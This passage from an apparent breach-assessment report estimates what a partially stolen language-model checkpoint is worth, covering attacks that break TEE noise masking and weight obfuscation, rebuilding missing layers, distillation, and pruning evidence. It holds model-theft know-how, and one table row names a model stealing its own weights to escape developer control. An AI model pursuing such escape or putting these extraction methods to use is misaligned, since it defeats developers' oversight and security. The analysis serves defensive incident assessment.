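In a further test, the attacker lacked one large matrix and the normalisation weights that follow it in every layer, about a third of the network. The attacker froze everything else and trained the missing weights from scratch. On LLaMA2-7B this gave 5.3% on GSM8k and 4.9% on SQuAD, hardly better than having no weights. The attacker who lacked a fifth of the layers but had the rest intact scored 12.6% and 25.9%. The comparison fits the idea that weights missing from every layer are harder to replace than weights missing from only a few, but it is only suggestive, because the tests also differ in how much was missing and which weights the attacker trained.

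### When the stolen weights are in disguise

Li, Xie and colleagues ran that last test to support their own scheme, TransLinkGuard. It leaves all the weights readable but shuffles the rows or columns of the matrices in each layer and keeps the order in the TEE. Guessing the order is infeasible because LLaMA2-7B's running vector has 4,096 numbers, which can be arranged in 4,096! orders. A thief who copied the files would have all the weights but not a working model, as with the scrambled blocks in the previous section.

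The disguise failed for a reason unrelated to the weights. Before the TEE gives data to the GPU, it adds random noise, and afterwards it subtracts the effect of the noise from the result. Calculating that effect for completely fresh noise takes too long, so practical versions store a few noise vectors in advance and mix them in random proportions:

m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

The noise m always lies in the same K-dimensional space, however the TEE picks the proportions α, and that space is tiny compared with the 4,096 dimensions of the data. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that an attacker who watches enough of the traffic can identify this space, remove the noise and work out the shuffling. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes, and the paper reports that it scales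 to models with 405 billion weights. If each of LLaMA-3 8B's 32 layers takes as long, recovering the secrets of all of them takes a little over three hours, and the recovery cost ratio is practically zero.

The attack doesn't need a public model related to the victim model, so it is relevant to models trained from scratch. But it needs recorded traffic between the TEE and the GPU, which a thief with only the shuffled files lacks. Saini and colleagues list SLIP among the systems that mask data in a similar way, but they demonstrate their attacks on other systems.

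An attack from September 2026 does use a public relative. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that seven published disguises are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

W is the true matrix and W̃ the disguised one. S changes a small fraction of the entries, L adds a matrix built from a few simple patterns, D multiplies each column by its own number, and Π reorders the columns. None of these operations changes a column's direction much. If D doubles the column (3, 4), for example, the result is (6, 8), which points the same way. The attacker could therefore restore the original order by matching each disguised column to the column of the public model that pointed in nearly the same direction.

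To remove L, the attacker also needed several copies of the same matrix, each disguised differently. A final round of fine-tuning needed at most 1% of the task's training data. The researchers tested two older models, BERT-Base and ViT-Base, and two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They counted an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy was within five percentage points of the victim's, and report that their attack extracted close copies of models protected by the existing defences. They then designed stronger disguises, against which the attacker did no better, on average, than someone with no weights. But they tested these only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguises.

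Disguised weights are therefore not enough reason to rate a breach as minor. A team would also need to know whether anyone has broken the disguise the company used.

### The public ancestor

Nearly all of these attackers had advantages that a thief might not have. The victim models were small, and many were fine-tuned from a model that anyone could download. Zhang and colleagues' attacker filled in the missing parts from that public model, and they fit the surrounding layers because the victim had been fine-tuned from it. A frontier model trained from scratch has no such public ancestor, so a thief with 60 of its 80 layers would have nothing that fits in the other 20.

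The objection is serious, but the public ancestor does not fully explain the results of the image experiments. The attacker with none of the stolen weights also started from the public model and trained on the same images, but reached only 15% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18. The other attackers reached 70% to 79%, and the difference came from the stolen weights. The experiment cannot show how much those weights would have helped without the public model's weights to fill the gaps.

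A study of merged models gives a partial answer. Organisations sometimes fine-tune the same public model for different tasks, then average the weights to get one model that can do all of them. To protect their work, they may share only the early layers for averaging and keep the later ones private. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging* (Wu, Hao and Lim, a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) examines what a dishonest participant can do with another's shared layers. The study used three sizes of the image part of CLIP, a public model that links images with text. Participants shared 75% of the layers, and the attacker could send the victim about 100 queries.

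The attacker kept the known layers fixed and trained a replacement for the private ones. An attacker who knew the design of the private layers started the replacement from the public model's weights, while one who did not had to build a substitute network of a different shape. The table gives the copy's accuracy for two victim models, one trained to recognise textures and the other trained on satellite images. The last row is the accuracy of the partly merged model, which Wu and colleagues use as the threshold for a successful attack.

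| What the attacker knows | Textures: small, medium, large model | Satellite images: small, medium, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the victim's layers nor their design | 2%, 2%, 2% | 16%, 18%, 15% |
| The victim's shared layers | 37%, 9%, 2% | 54%, 31%, 24% |
| The shared layers and some of the victim's data | 68%, 61%, 31% | 97%, 96%, 79% |
| The shared layers and the private layers' design | 85%, 78%, 98% | 98%, 99%, 53% |
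| Bar for success | 53%, 55%, 73% | 68%, 79%, 95% |

An attacker with three quarters of the layers failed in all six cases without a suitable starting point for the rest, but succeeded in five when the rest started from the public weights. In the large texture model, accuracy rose from 2% to 98%. Part of that gain may come from having replacement layers of the right shape, since the experiment changes the shape and the starting weights together.

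Wu and colleagues instead conclude that the shared layers and the training data need protection more than the design does, because an attacker who knew only the design failed every time. The results are uneven, and a hundred queries is too few to show what a patient attacker could do. The results do support the objection in one respect, since 75% of a model's layers can be worth little to someone with a small budget and nothing that fits in place of the missing layers.

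A larger budget may change this even without an ancestor. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studies attempts to infer a model's weights from the power a chip draws while running it. The power draw is a side channel, a physical trace of a computation that reveals something about the data. The attack recovers layers in order from the input but fails at some depth, so the attacker gets only the early layers. Qaiss and colleagues kept those layers, gave the others random weights, and fine-tuned the result on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes.

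They measured how many labelled images the attacker needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original model's accuracy. They tested three classifiers with 8, 11 and 21 layers and between 550,000 and 11 million weights. For all three, the attacker needed fewer images when more layers had been recovered, and they describe the reduction as substantial. Copies that kept more of the stolen layers were also more useful for designing images that fool the original.

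This is the clearest case of part of a model saving work when the model has no public ancestor, but the setup favored the attacker. Qaiss and colleagues simulated the measurements without noise, and with realistic noise, recovery failed at the first layer. They do not expect their technique to scale to large language models. The savings may not carry over to those models either. Early layers of image classifiers tend to learn general features such as edges and textures, so the early layers of any decent classifier might have provided some of the same benefit.

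A developer also has to check, for each model, whether a thief could get an ancestor. The company may have released a smaller-scale update or an earlier version from the same training run, or lost one in a previous breach. These weights could fill gaps as the public classifiers did, provided the later model was made by further training the earlier one. A separately trained model from the same company would not help.

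Zhang and colleagues' explanation also implies a disadvantage for the developer of a frontier model. Only the changes since the public version are private in a fine-tuned classifier, whereas every weight in a frontier model trained from scratch is private and cost money to train. The stolen part of a frontier model therefore contains more that the thief could not get elsewhere, though the thief will find it harder to complete. TEESlice doesn't solve this problem because it depends on having a public model to expose.

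### What the language-model evidence leaves open

The tests on LLaMA2-7B and ChatGLM-6B appear to be the largest published ones on language models in which an attacker lacked whole layers and tried to rebuild the model. They are also the closest to the case of a thief who has no ancestor of the stolen model. The missing weights seem to have started out untrained, because Li, Xie and colleagues mention only copying the stolen weights into a new model of the same design, and an attacker with all the weights hidden scored 1% on GSM8k and 0% on PubMedQA. We can't be certain they were untrained, since the tests followed Zhang and colleagues' method, which fills the gaps from a public model.

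Saini and colleagues worked with much larger models, but their attacker had every weight, though shuffled. Brown and colleagues' transplant shows that a single layer can be reused, but it doesn't show what restoring the original model would take.

None of the experiments on partly hidden weights gives a recovery cost ratio, because they measure how accurate the copy becomes on a small fixed budget, not how much compute a full recovery would take. A thief who reaches 16% on GSM8k with 75 examples might need a thousandth or a tenth of the original training compute to reach 43%. The tasks were also narrow and did not test the general abilities that make a commercial model valuable.

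There appears to be no published test that removes a quarter or half of a large language model trained from scratch, has an attacker train replacement layers on ordinary text, and records the cost of matching the original. That cost could be high, because the new layers would have to learn much of what the old ones did, or low, because the surviving layers already determine what the missing ones must receive and produce. A later section covers studies that remove layers without an attacker, which give some evidence of how much the missing layers contribute.

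## The view that the worth depends on who the thief is

The two views described so far base the fragment's worth on how much training a thief would still need. On the third view, its worth also depends on who the thief is. A thief will repair a stolen model only if the result beats whatever they could get without it, and thieves differ widely in what else they can get. The same sixty layers might be useless to an extortion gang but save a state laboratory months of work.

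Let V be the value of the repaired model to a particular thief, and C what the repair costs them. Let V′ and C′ be the same two amounts for the best model the thief could get some other way. As a source of a working model, the fragment is worth

(V − C) − (V′ − C′)

to that thief, or nothing if the result is negative, because nobody has to use what they stole. The recovery cost ratio compares C with the cost of training from scratch, which suits a thief whose only other option is a training run of their own. Most thieves can download a model for free. For them C′ is close to zero, and the question is how much better the repaired model would be than the free one.

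### Why a fragment resembles a trade secret

A thief with a complete model needs very little else. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, lists only the computing power to run the model, estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Reproducing the weights requires the training compute, the data and the developer's improvements to the training method. According to RAND, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and recent frontier models have probably cost more.

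A thief with only part of a model needs some of the items on the longer list, so it matters much more who the thief is. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) similarly contrast weights with know-how. A complete weight file is useful at once, whereas a stolen training recipe helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. In this respect an incomplete checkpoint is more like the recipe. They add that a thief who can't use an insight might sell it to someone who can. A thief might sell a fragment in the same way, so an incident team can't dismiss a use just because the thief couldn't manage it alone.

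### Who could afford a repair

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time and budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
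| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months, up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year, up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with state support | Years, up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Suppose the model cost $78 million to train and each thief could spend as much on repairing it as on stealing it. An OC3 group could pay for about 1.3% of the original training, an OC4 operation for about 13%, and an OC5 operation for the whole run more than twelve times over. At the ratio of 0.6 that Long and colleagues measured for scrambled weights, a repair would cost about $47 million, which only the OC5 operation could afford.

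This comparison is rough because the classes describe the break-in rather than the thief's ability to repair a model. An intelligence service might be very good at breaking in but work for a country with few GPUs. An insider counts as OC3 and may have no money, but one who is a senior researcher knows how the developer trained the model and could take that knowledge to a rival with a data centre. The team therefore also needs to estimate whether the thief or a likely buyer has the compute, the training text and people who have trained a large model before.

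That estimate also depends on what else the thief took. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee remarks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. A thief who has ten layers and the training code is better placed to rebuild the rest than one who has only the layers.

### What thieves might want a model for

Banerjee's post lists seven points, which he says he wrote hastily. It gives no data, and the first two points are reasons why a theft would disappoint the thief. It still helps separate aims that need a working model at once from aims that can wait. Banerjee had complete models in mind, so the right-hand column below applies his list to an incomplete one.

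| Aim | With an incomplete copy |
|---|---|
| Sell access to the model | Banerjee expects no profit even from a complete copy, and a repair adds to the cost |
| Learn the developer's research secrets | The tensors show part of the design, but the thief cannot question a model that doesn't run |
| Use the model without its safeguards | The thief has to repair it first, and an open-weight model may serve as well |
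| Sell the weights to another state | The price depends on whether the buyer can repair them |
| Speed up AI research with an unreleased model | The repair has to restore nearly full ability, and there is no public substitute |
| Escape the developer's control, where the thief is the model itself | The copy cannot act until someone completes it |
| Publish the weights on principle | Anyone who downloads them can attempt the repair |

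A criminal who wants help with fraud or hacking needs a working model soon. Removing a stolen model's safeguards would take some fine-tuning, but the criminal could fine-tune a free model the same way without first replacing missing layers. Most fragments therefore have no value to such a thief as a source of a working model.

Banerjee sees the most value in unreleased models that speed up AI research. He imagines an internal model that makes research five times as fast. If a rival laboratory stole part of it, stopped all other work for six months to repair it, and then used it for three, it would complete fifteen months' worth of research, compared with nine if it had ignored the fragment. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, and a repaired copy that fell a little short of the original might speed up research much less. But the example shows why a laboratory might attempt a repair that a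 criminal would not.

He is sceptical about selling weights. He thinks a state might pay $100 million or more, but that the price drops if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier.

### What a thief can get without the theft

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier.

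Another alternative is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It also lets a competitor with paid access to a model copy some of its abilities without having its weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

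The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026). They name those three companies and also Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They also allege that such companies need significantly less time and money to train a frontier model.

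How much less is unclear. DeepSeek reported that training one of its models cost $5.6 million. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies object that this figure leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run, and that outside analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had said in April 2026 that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

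The accusers have commercial or political interests, and the Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed to have matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and critics at once attributed the success to distillation. Neither Moonshot's claim nor the critics' charge shows what distillation alone contributed.

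Still, any laboratory with paid access to a public model can learn from its answers, a method called distillation, without breaking in. A stolen fragment of that model has to offer more than distillation would. Outsiders can't distill a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, because they can't see its outputs, so a thief has fewer alternatives to a fragment of an unreleased model.

Distillation can also make a fragment more useful. The attackers in the earlier experiments on image classifiers trained their incomplete copies on the victim's answers. A laboratory with many layers of a public model could likewise train the layers it lacks on the live model's outputs. No published experiment appears to measure how much this would save on a large language model.

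The value of a fragment can therefore change after the theft. Help Net Security reports that the agencies advise providers to limit the depth of reasoning in answers to suspected distillers, or to route their requests to weaker models. If those measures work, some laboratories will have worse alternatives to any stolen layers they hold, so those layers will be worth more to them.

### A six-month repair against a free download

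A thief racing against public models has to count the months a repair takes. One way to do this is to measure every model's ability in months of progress, setting the best publicly available model on the day of the theft at zero. Let

- a = the stolen model's lead over the best public model when the thief takes it (zero for a model already on sale)
- R = the months the repair takes
- d = the ability the repair fails to restore, in months of progress
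- L = how far the thief's best alternative trails the best public model

When the repair is finished, the stolen model stands at a − d. Over the same R months the best public model has advanced to R, so the alternative stands at R − L. The stolen model is the better one only if a − d > R − L, or

R + d < L + a

Suppose a thief has part of a model that is already on sale, needs six months to repair it, and restores most of its ability, leaving it two months of progress short of the full model. The left side is 6 + 2 = 8. If the alternative is an open-weight model four months behind, the right side is 4. When the repair is finished, the open-weight model available by then is four months of progress ahead of the repaired one. Even a perfect repair would have left the thief two months behind. The table gives this case and three others.

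| Thief and fragment | R + d | L + a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, model on sale, six-month repair | 8 | 4 | The free download is four months better |
| Well-equipped laboratory, model on sale, one-month repair that loses one month of ability | 2 | 4 | The stolen model is two months better |
| The same laboratory, if its own models trail by two months | 2 | 2 | No gain |
| Small group, unreleased model five months ahead, six-month repair | 8 | 9 | The stolen model is one month better |

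A fragment probably helps most a laboratory that has plenty of compute and staff but whose own models are well behind. As the third row suggests, the richest thief may not gain the most, because a leading laboratory can repair a model quickly but already has good models.

The calculation leaves out the cost of repairing the fragment, and including it would lower the fragment's worth further. It also assumes that progress stays steady and companies keep releasing open models. The four-month lag is an estimate for general ability, and open models may trail by more in a skill the thief cares about. An incident team with test results for both models could redo the calculation using the lag in that skill.

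### Reading the design from a fragment

Some uses of stolen weights don't require a model that runs. Tensor shapes show a model's dimensions, and a thief needs only a few of these to work out its size. In a standard transformer with a running vector of width d, attention uses four matrices of about d × d. The feed-forward block commonly widens the vector fourfold and narrows it again, which takes two matrices of d × 4d. A layer therefore has about

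4d² + 8d² = 12d²

weights. For BLOOM this formula reproduces the 2.5 billion weights per layer given earlier, so a thief with one complete layer and the index file could have worked out the size of the whole model. A mixture-of-experts model needs a different formula, but the headers of its files show the number and size of the experts too.

OpenAI treated even one of these numbers as confidential. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that a customer could recover a model's output matrix, and with it the width of the running vector, from a paid API's answers. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the full matrix for two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They did not extract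 that model's matrix, to protect its weights, but estimated that doing so would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response to the attack. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer, and no obvious way to extend the attack beyond it. The companies' reaction shows that they wanted to keep such details secret and stop a line of attack that others might improve, but it is weak evidence that a thief could profit from the layer alone.

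A matrix copied from a file would give a thief more information than the one Carlini and colleagues recovered, which was nearly exact but only up to an unknown matrix that mixes its columns. Because of this ambiguity, which a copied matrix doesn't have, the recovered matrix would not have fitted onto the layer before it. The unknown matrix is much like the bridge matrix that separates Long and colleagues' scrambled blocks.

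This kind of information loses value with time. Carlini and colleagues could publish the widths of ada and babbage without harm because OpenAI had retired those models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some technical advantages last only weeks, while others may last for years.

The value of design details also depends on the thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind a model. A new arrangement of experts or attention matrices would be visible in the tensors, and a laboratory could copy it in its next model, but the tensors would reveal little about how the developer cleaned its data or scheduled its training. Banerjee expects weights to reveal little beyond the architecture,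 unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. Extracting secrets from those documents would require a working copy of the model.

A criminal has no direct use for knowing how wide a model's vectors are, but a competitor might pay for that information. On this view, a fragment too small for anyone to repair can still be worth something to a company that trains its own models.

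### Traces of the training data

The embedding matrix can suggest what text a model was trained on. If the model's input and output matrices are separate, the training text changes a token's row in the input matrix only when it contains that token. Rows for tokens that never appeared keep roughly their initial values, or shrink if the training method pulls unused weights towards zero. An unusual row for an obscure website's name or a phrase from spam therefore suggests that the training text contained it. Someone with the embedding matrix and the tokenizer could look for such rows without running the model.

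These hints point to kinds of text, but they can't reproduce a document or show how often the developer used a source. They might still embarrass a company that has said little about its data, or help a copyright holder decide where to look. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in the training set, is more precise. With the partly readable image classifiers in the previous section, such tests were more accurate than guessing, but that attacker had a working copy and the victim's answers. For a customer whose medical records went into a fine-tuned model, exposure through such a test may be the most serious part of the breach, even if the fragment saves little compute.

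### Attacks that carry over to the live model

A thief may also want a fragment to attack the model the developer still serves. Inputs that mislead one model often mislead a similar one, so an approximate copy lets an attacker look for weaknesses without sending each attempt to the provider. The copy can be much worse than the original at ordinary tasks and still help, as long as it fails in similar ways. Qaiss and colleagues' partial copies of small image classifiers were useful in this way.

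Carlini and colleagues suggest that even the single matrix they recovered might improve other attacks, but they did not test this. There appears to be no published measurement of how well attacks developed on a partial copy of a large language model carry over to the full model. If they do carry over, a low-budget thief could use a fragment to develop attacks, and no open-weight model would work as well, since an unrelated model may have different weaknesses. The fragment would be useful for this only while the developer still runs the same weights or close descendants of them.

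## Whether a model survives the loss of layers, experts or slices of its matrices

The three views differ first on how badly a language model performs when some of its weights are missing. Under the first view, a single gap would ruin the model, while under the second the remaining weights would preserve most of its performance.

Most of the evidence comes from pruning, in which engineers delete parts of their own models so that they take less compute to run. Many then repair some of the damage with a short fine-tuning run, called healing. These experiments show how models behave with weights missing, although an engineer chooses which weights to delete, while a thief has only the weights that were transferred.

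### Why a transformer can run with layers missing

The first view stresses that each layer depends on the one before it. But a layer only adds a correction to the running vector and passes on the sum:

x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ)

Here x_ℓ is the running vector as it enters layer ℓ, and f_ℓ(x_ℓ) is that layer's correction. Over all L layers, the final vector is the original embedding plus every correction:

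x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1})

If layer ℓ is missing, the next layer receives x_ℓ instead of x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ). Suppose x_ℓ is (10, 4) and the missing layer would have added (0.2, −0.1). The next layer gets (10, 4) instead of (10.2, 3.9), which is close enough for it to compute a sensible correction.

A missing layer therefore does less harm than a mismatched one. The scrambled layers that Long and colleagues stitched together failed because the rotations had changed the meaning of every direction in the vector, whereas removing a layer leaves those meanings unchanged.

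Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* to predict which gaps do the most harm. Losing an early layer should do more harm than losing a late one, because its correction feeds into every later layer. Scattered gaps should do more harm than a single run of missing layers, because each gap joins layers that were never neighbours in training. The team measured how far the running vector turns from layer to layer in seven open models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion weights. It generally turned least across the deeper layers, but a great deal at the last one, which they advise never to remove.

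A layer can be essential even if it barely changes the direction of the vector passing through it. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) deleted layers one at a time from three open models and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo changes the vector only slightly, but later layers amplify that change, so deleting the layer reduced accuracy by 66% on average. Across the three models, how much a layer turned the vector was a weak to moderate predictor of how much accuracy fell without it.

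The damage also depended on the task. Without layer 14, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on a maths dataset and about 1% on a coding dataset. Layers can also compensate for one another, so the effect of losing several differs from the sum of the effects of losing each. When Hinostroza and colleagues ranked the layers of Mistral-7B once and deleted the eight that seemed least important for maths, accuracy on that dataset was 0.22. When they ranked the layers again after each deletion, they deleted a different eight and accuracy was 0.44. An incident team that wants to know what a thief's copy can do therefore has to test its own copy with all the missing layers deleted together.

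### Losing a run of layers from Llama-2-70B

Gromov and colleagues tested their prediction by deleting the consecutive run of layers across which the vector turned least. The largest model they pruned was Meta's Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. Its MMLU score stayed close to the original 69% until 40% to 50% of the layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The same collapse came sooner in other models, at about 35% of layers removed for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for models in the Qwen family.

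Healing Llama-2-70B took only 5,000 steps of LoRA training on 328 million tokens of public web text. That is well under a tenth of a percent of the trillions of tokens needed to pre-train a model of this size. The model was first compressed to 4 bits per weight, so each experiment fitted on a single GPU with 40 GB of memory.

The simplest pruning method Gromov and colleagues tested matters most for a breach assessment. They deleted the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything to choose them. The pruned model did poorly, and its scores fell rapidly as they removed more layers. After healing, a small amount of fine-tuning, it did about as well as a model whose deleted layers were chosen by measurement. A thief who lacked the deepest layers could do this fine-tuning too, since it doesn't require the complete model. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the connection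 between the layers on either side of the gap and doesn't teach the model anything new.

The error in predicting the next token of web text, however, rose steadily with each layer removed, even after healing. Scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell with any amount of pruning. Long answers did not seem to cause the drop, because the model's MMLU score stayed fairly flat as layers were removed even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers store and retrieve most of the knowledge, while deeper layers matter for more complicated computation such as mathematical reasoning.

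Hinostroza and colleagues repeated this test on a smaller model, LLaMA-3-8B, and found that part of the drop came from choosing the wrong layers. When they chose layers by their effect on accuracy, removing two layers barely lowered the GSM8K score, and the HellaSwag score stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed. A thief with a partial checkpoint can't choose which layers are missing, as an engineer pruning the model can.

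A thief who wants a chatbot that answers factual questions may find a model missing a quarter of its layers good enough after a day or so of work on modest hardware, which supports the second view. A thief who wants the reasoning ability that makes a frontier model valuable would have to restore what the missing layers did, which healing does not do. The healing run's tiny cost also can't be used as a recovery cost ratio, because the healed model is not as good as the original.

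### Losing layers at random

Hinostroza and colleagues also deleted layers of LLaMA-3-8B at random, which is closer to accidental loss. They removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the layers, repeated the random draw five times, and compared the results with those from deleting layers chosen by their effect on accuracy. The table gives MMLU scores and the average over all eight of their tests, calculated from their figures. Guessing would average about 34% across the eight tests.

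| Layers removed | MMLU before healing | MMLU after healing | Eight tests after healing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | not healed | 70.0% (not healed) |
| 25%, chosen | 63.0% | 61.6% | 73.2% |
| 25%, random | 25.5% | 34.6% | 62.7% |
| 50%, chosen | 55.6% | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| 50%, random | 24.9% | 25.7% | 46.9% |
| 75%, chosen | 25.5% | 25.8% | 41.6% |
| 75%, random | 24.3% | 25.2% | 39.9% |

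The paper describes removing a random 25% of layers as competitive after healing, and on some tests it was. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, recovered to 78.7%, against 84.2% when the layers were chosen deliberately. But accuracy on MMLU recovered only to 34.6%, not far above guessing. Healing restored much less when half the layers were gone, and with three quarters gone the model was close to useless whichever layers were removed.

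The healing in this experiment was also generous. For each test, the damaged model was trained for up to ten passes over that test's own training questions, and the best result was reported. This explains why some pruned models beat the intact one, which had no such training and would presumably have improved too. The process produced a separate specialist model for each of the eight tests, all of which were multiple choice. A thief who wanted one general model would have to train on broad text and could expect less recovery from the same amount of training.

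So the result depends heavily on which layers happen to be lost. The random draws left gaps throughout the model and sometimes removed layers that no others could replace, and a few passes of fine-tuning could not make up for these losses on a broad exam.

### Losing experts

A thief who has part of every layer of a mixture-of-experts model can still lack some of the experts. Suppose a model has 2 TB of weights in 80 layers, saved as 400 files of 5 GB each, or five per layer. A thief missing one file would lack about a fifth of one layer, mostly expert weights.

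The remaining experts can partly make up for the missing ones, since software can send a token to the router's next choice. How well this works depends on how much the experts overlap. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of all the experts within each layer of two models, one with 64 experts per layer and the other with 128. By all three of the paper's measures, the number of truly different experts in a layer was at most 63% to 65% of the actual number.

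Engineers use this overlap to delete many experts. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) estimates how much a layer's output would change if one expert were removed and the next choice replaced it, then deletes the experts whose removal would change the output least. Song and Zheng tested the pruned models, without any repair, on nine tasks that include competition maths, programming, long documents and tool use. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 61.6 when intact, 62.1 with a quarter of its experts deleted and 58.7 with half deleted. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 44.8, 44.5 and 40.1 respectively.

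Some losses are larger than the averages suggest. With half its experts gone, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept its score on a function-writing test but fell from 62.8 to 49.2 on a set of graduate-level knowledge questions. Song and Zheng used sample texts covering maths, code, instructions and tools to choose which experts to remove, which may be why those skills declined less. The pruned model also reached its length limit more often than the intact one.

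When half of a model's experts are deleted, the method of choosing them matters greatly. Deleting the half that the router used least cut GLM-4.7-Flash's score on a maths competition from 31.7 to 0.

A thief's missing experts are more like a random sample. As a baseline, Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, randomly removed a quarter of the experts in every layer of two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B, and did not repair the models afterward. The table shows the percentages of correct answers. AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

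| Experts removed | gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b, MMLU | Mixtral, GSM8K | Mixtral, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 31.4 | 68.5 |
| Those with the weakest output when used (REAP) | 73.3 | 89.3 | 77.4 | 35.0 | 64.3 |
| A set chosen to spare the worst-hit subject (MESA) | 63.3 | 92.9 | 79.5 | 3.5 | 38.5 |
| Those the router uses least | 46.7 | 83.2 | 80.3 | 3.0 | 24.6 |
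| A random quarter | 33.3 | 78.5 | 74.8 | 20.7 | 52.6 |

Losing experts at random made gpt-oss-20b much worse at hard maths, but it still answered three quarters of the MMLU questions correctly. Many people would find that copy useful even if the thief had no money to repair it. Mixtral's performance fell further, perhaps because it has only eight experts per layer and each has a more distinct role.

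The Mixtral columns also show that two of the deliberate rules did much more damage than random loss, because they removed experts that the model relied on. An unlucky transfer could lose such experts too.

### A few experts that matter more than thousands of others

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a model can depend heavily on very few of its experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. Removing three particular ones raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86 and lowered its scores on GSM8K from 89.6% to 42.4% and on MMLU from 77.8% to 56.0%. Removing other experts at random left its perplexity at 8.71.

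Some experts, called super experts, each write a few extremely large numbers into the running vector, in some models thousands of times larger than typical values. Later layers depend on these numbers to control attention. When no other token is relevant, a model often has to direct its attention to one that carries little information, and the huge values mark these tokens. Without the super experts, this mechanism fails and attention goes wrong throughout the model.

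DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, has 15,677 experts, of which ten are super experts. Removing those ten cut its average score on a set of maths, science and programming tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, and the model solved none of the competition maths problems. Removing experts at random instead left the average at 75.5%.

This is the strongest evidence in the pruning literature for the first view, since losing less than 0.1% of its experts was enough to wreck a model. But Su and colleagues tested the models immediately after removing experts, so their results don't show how much compute a repair would take. A thief missing only three experts might be able to train replacements with little compute, keeping the rest of the model fixed.

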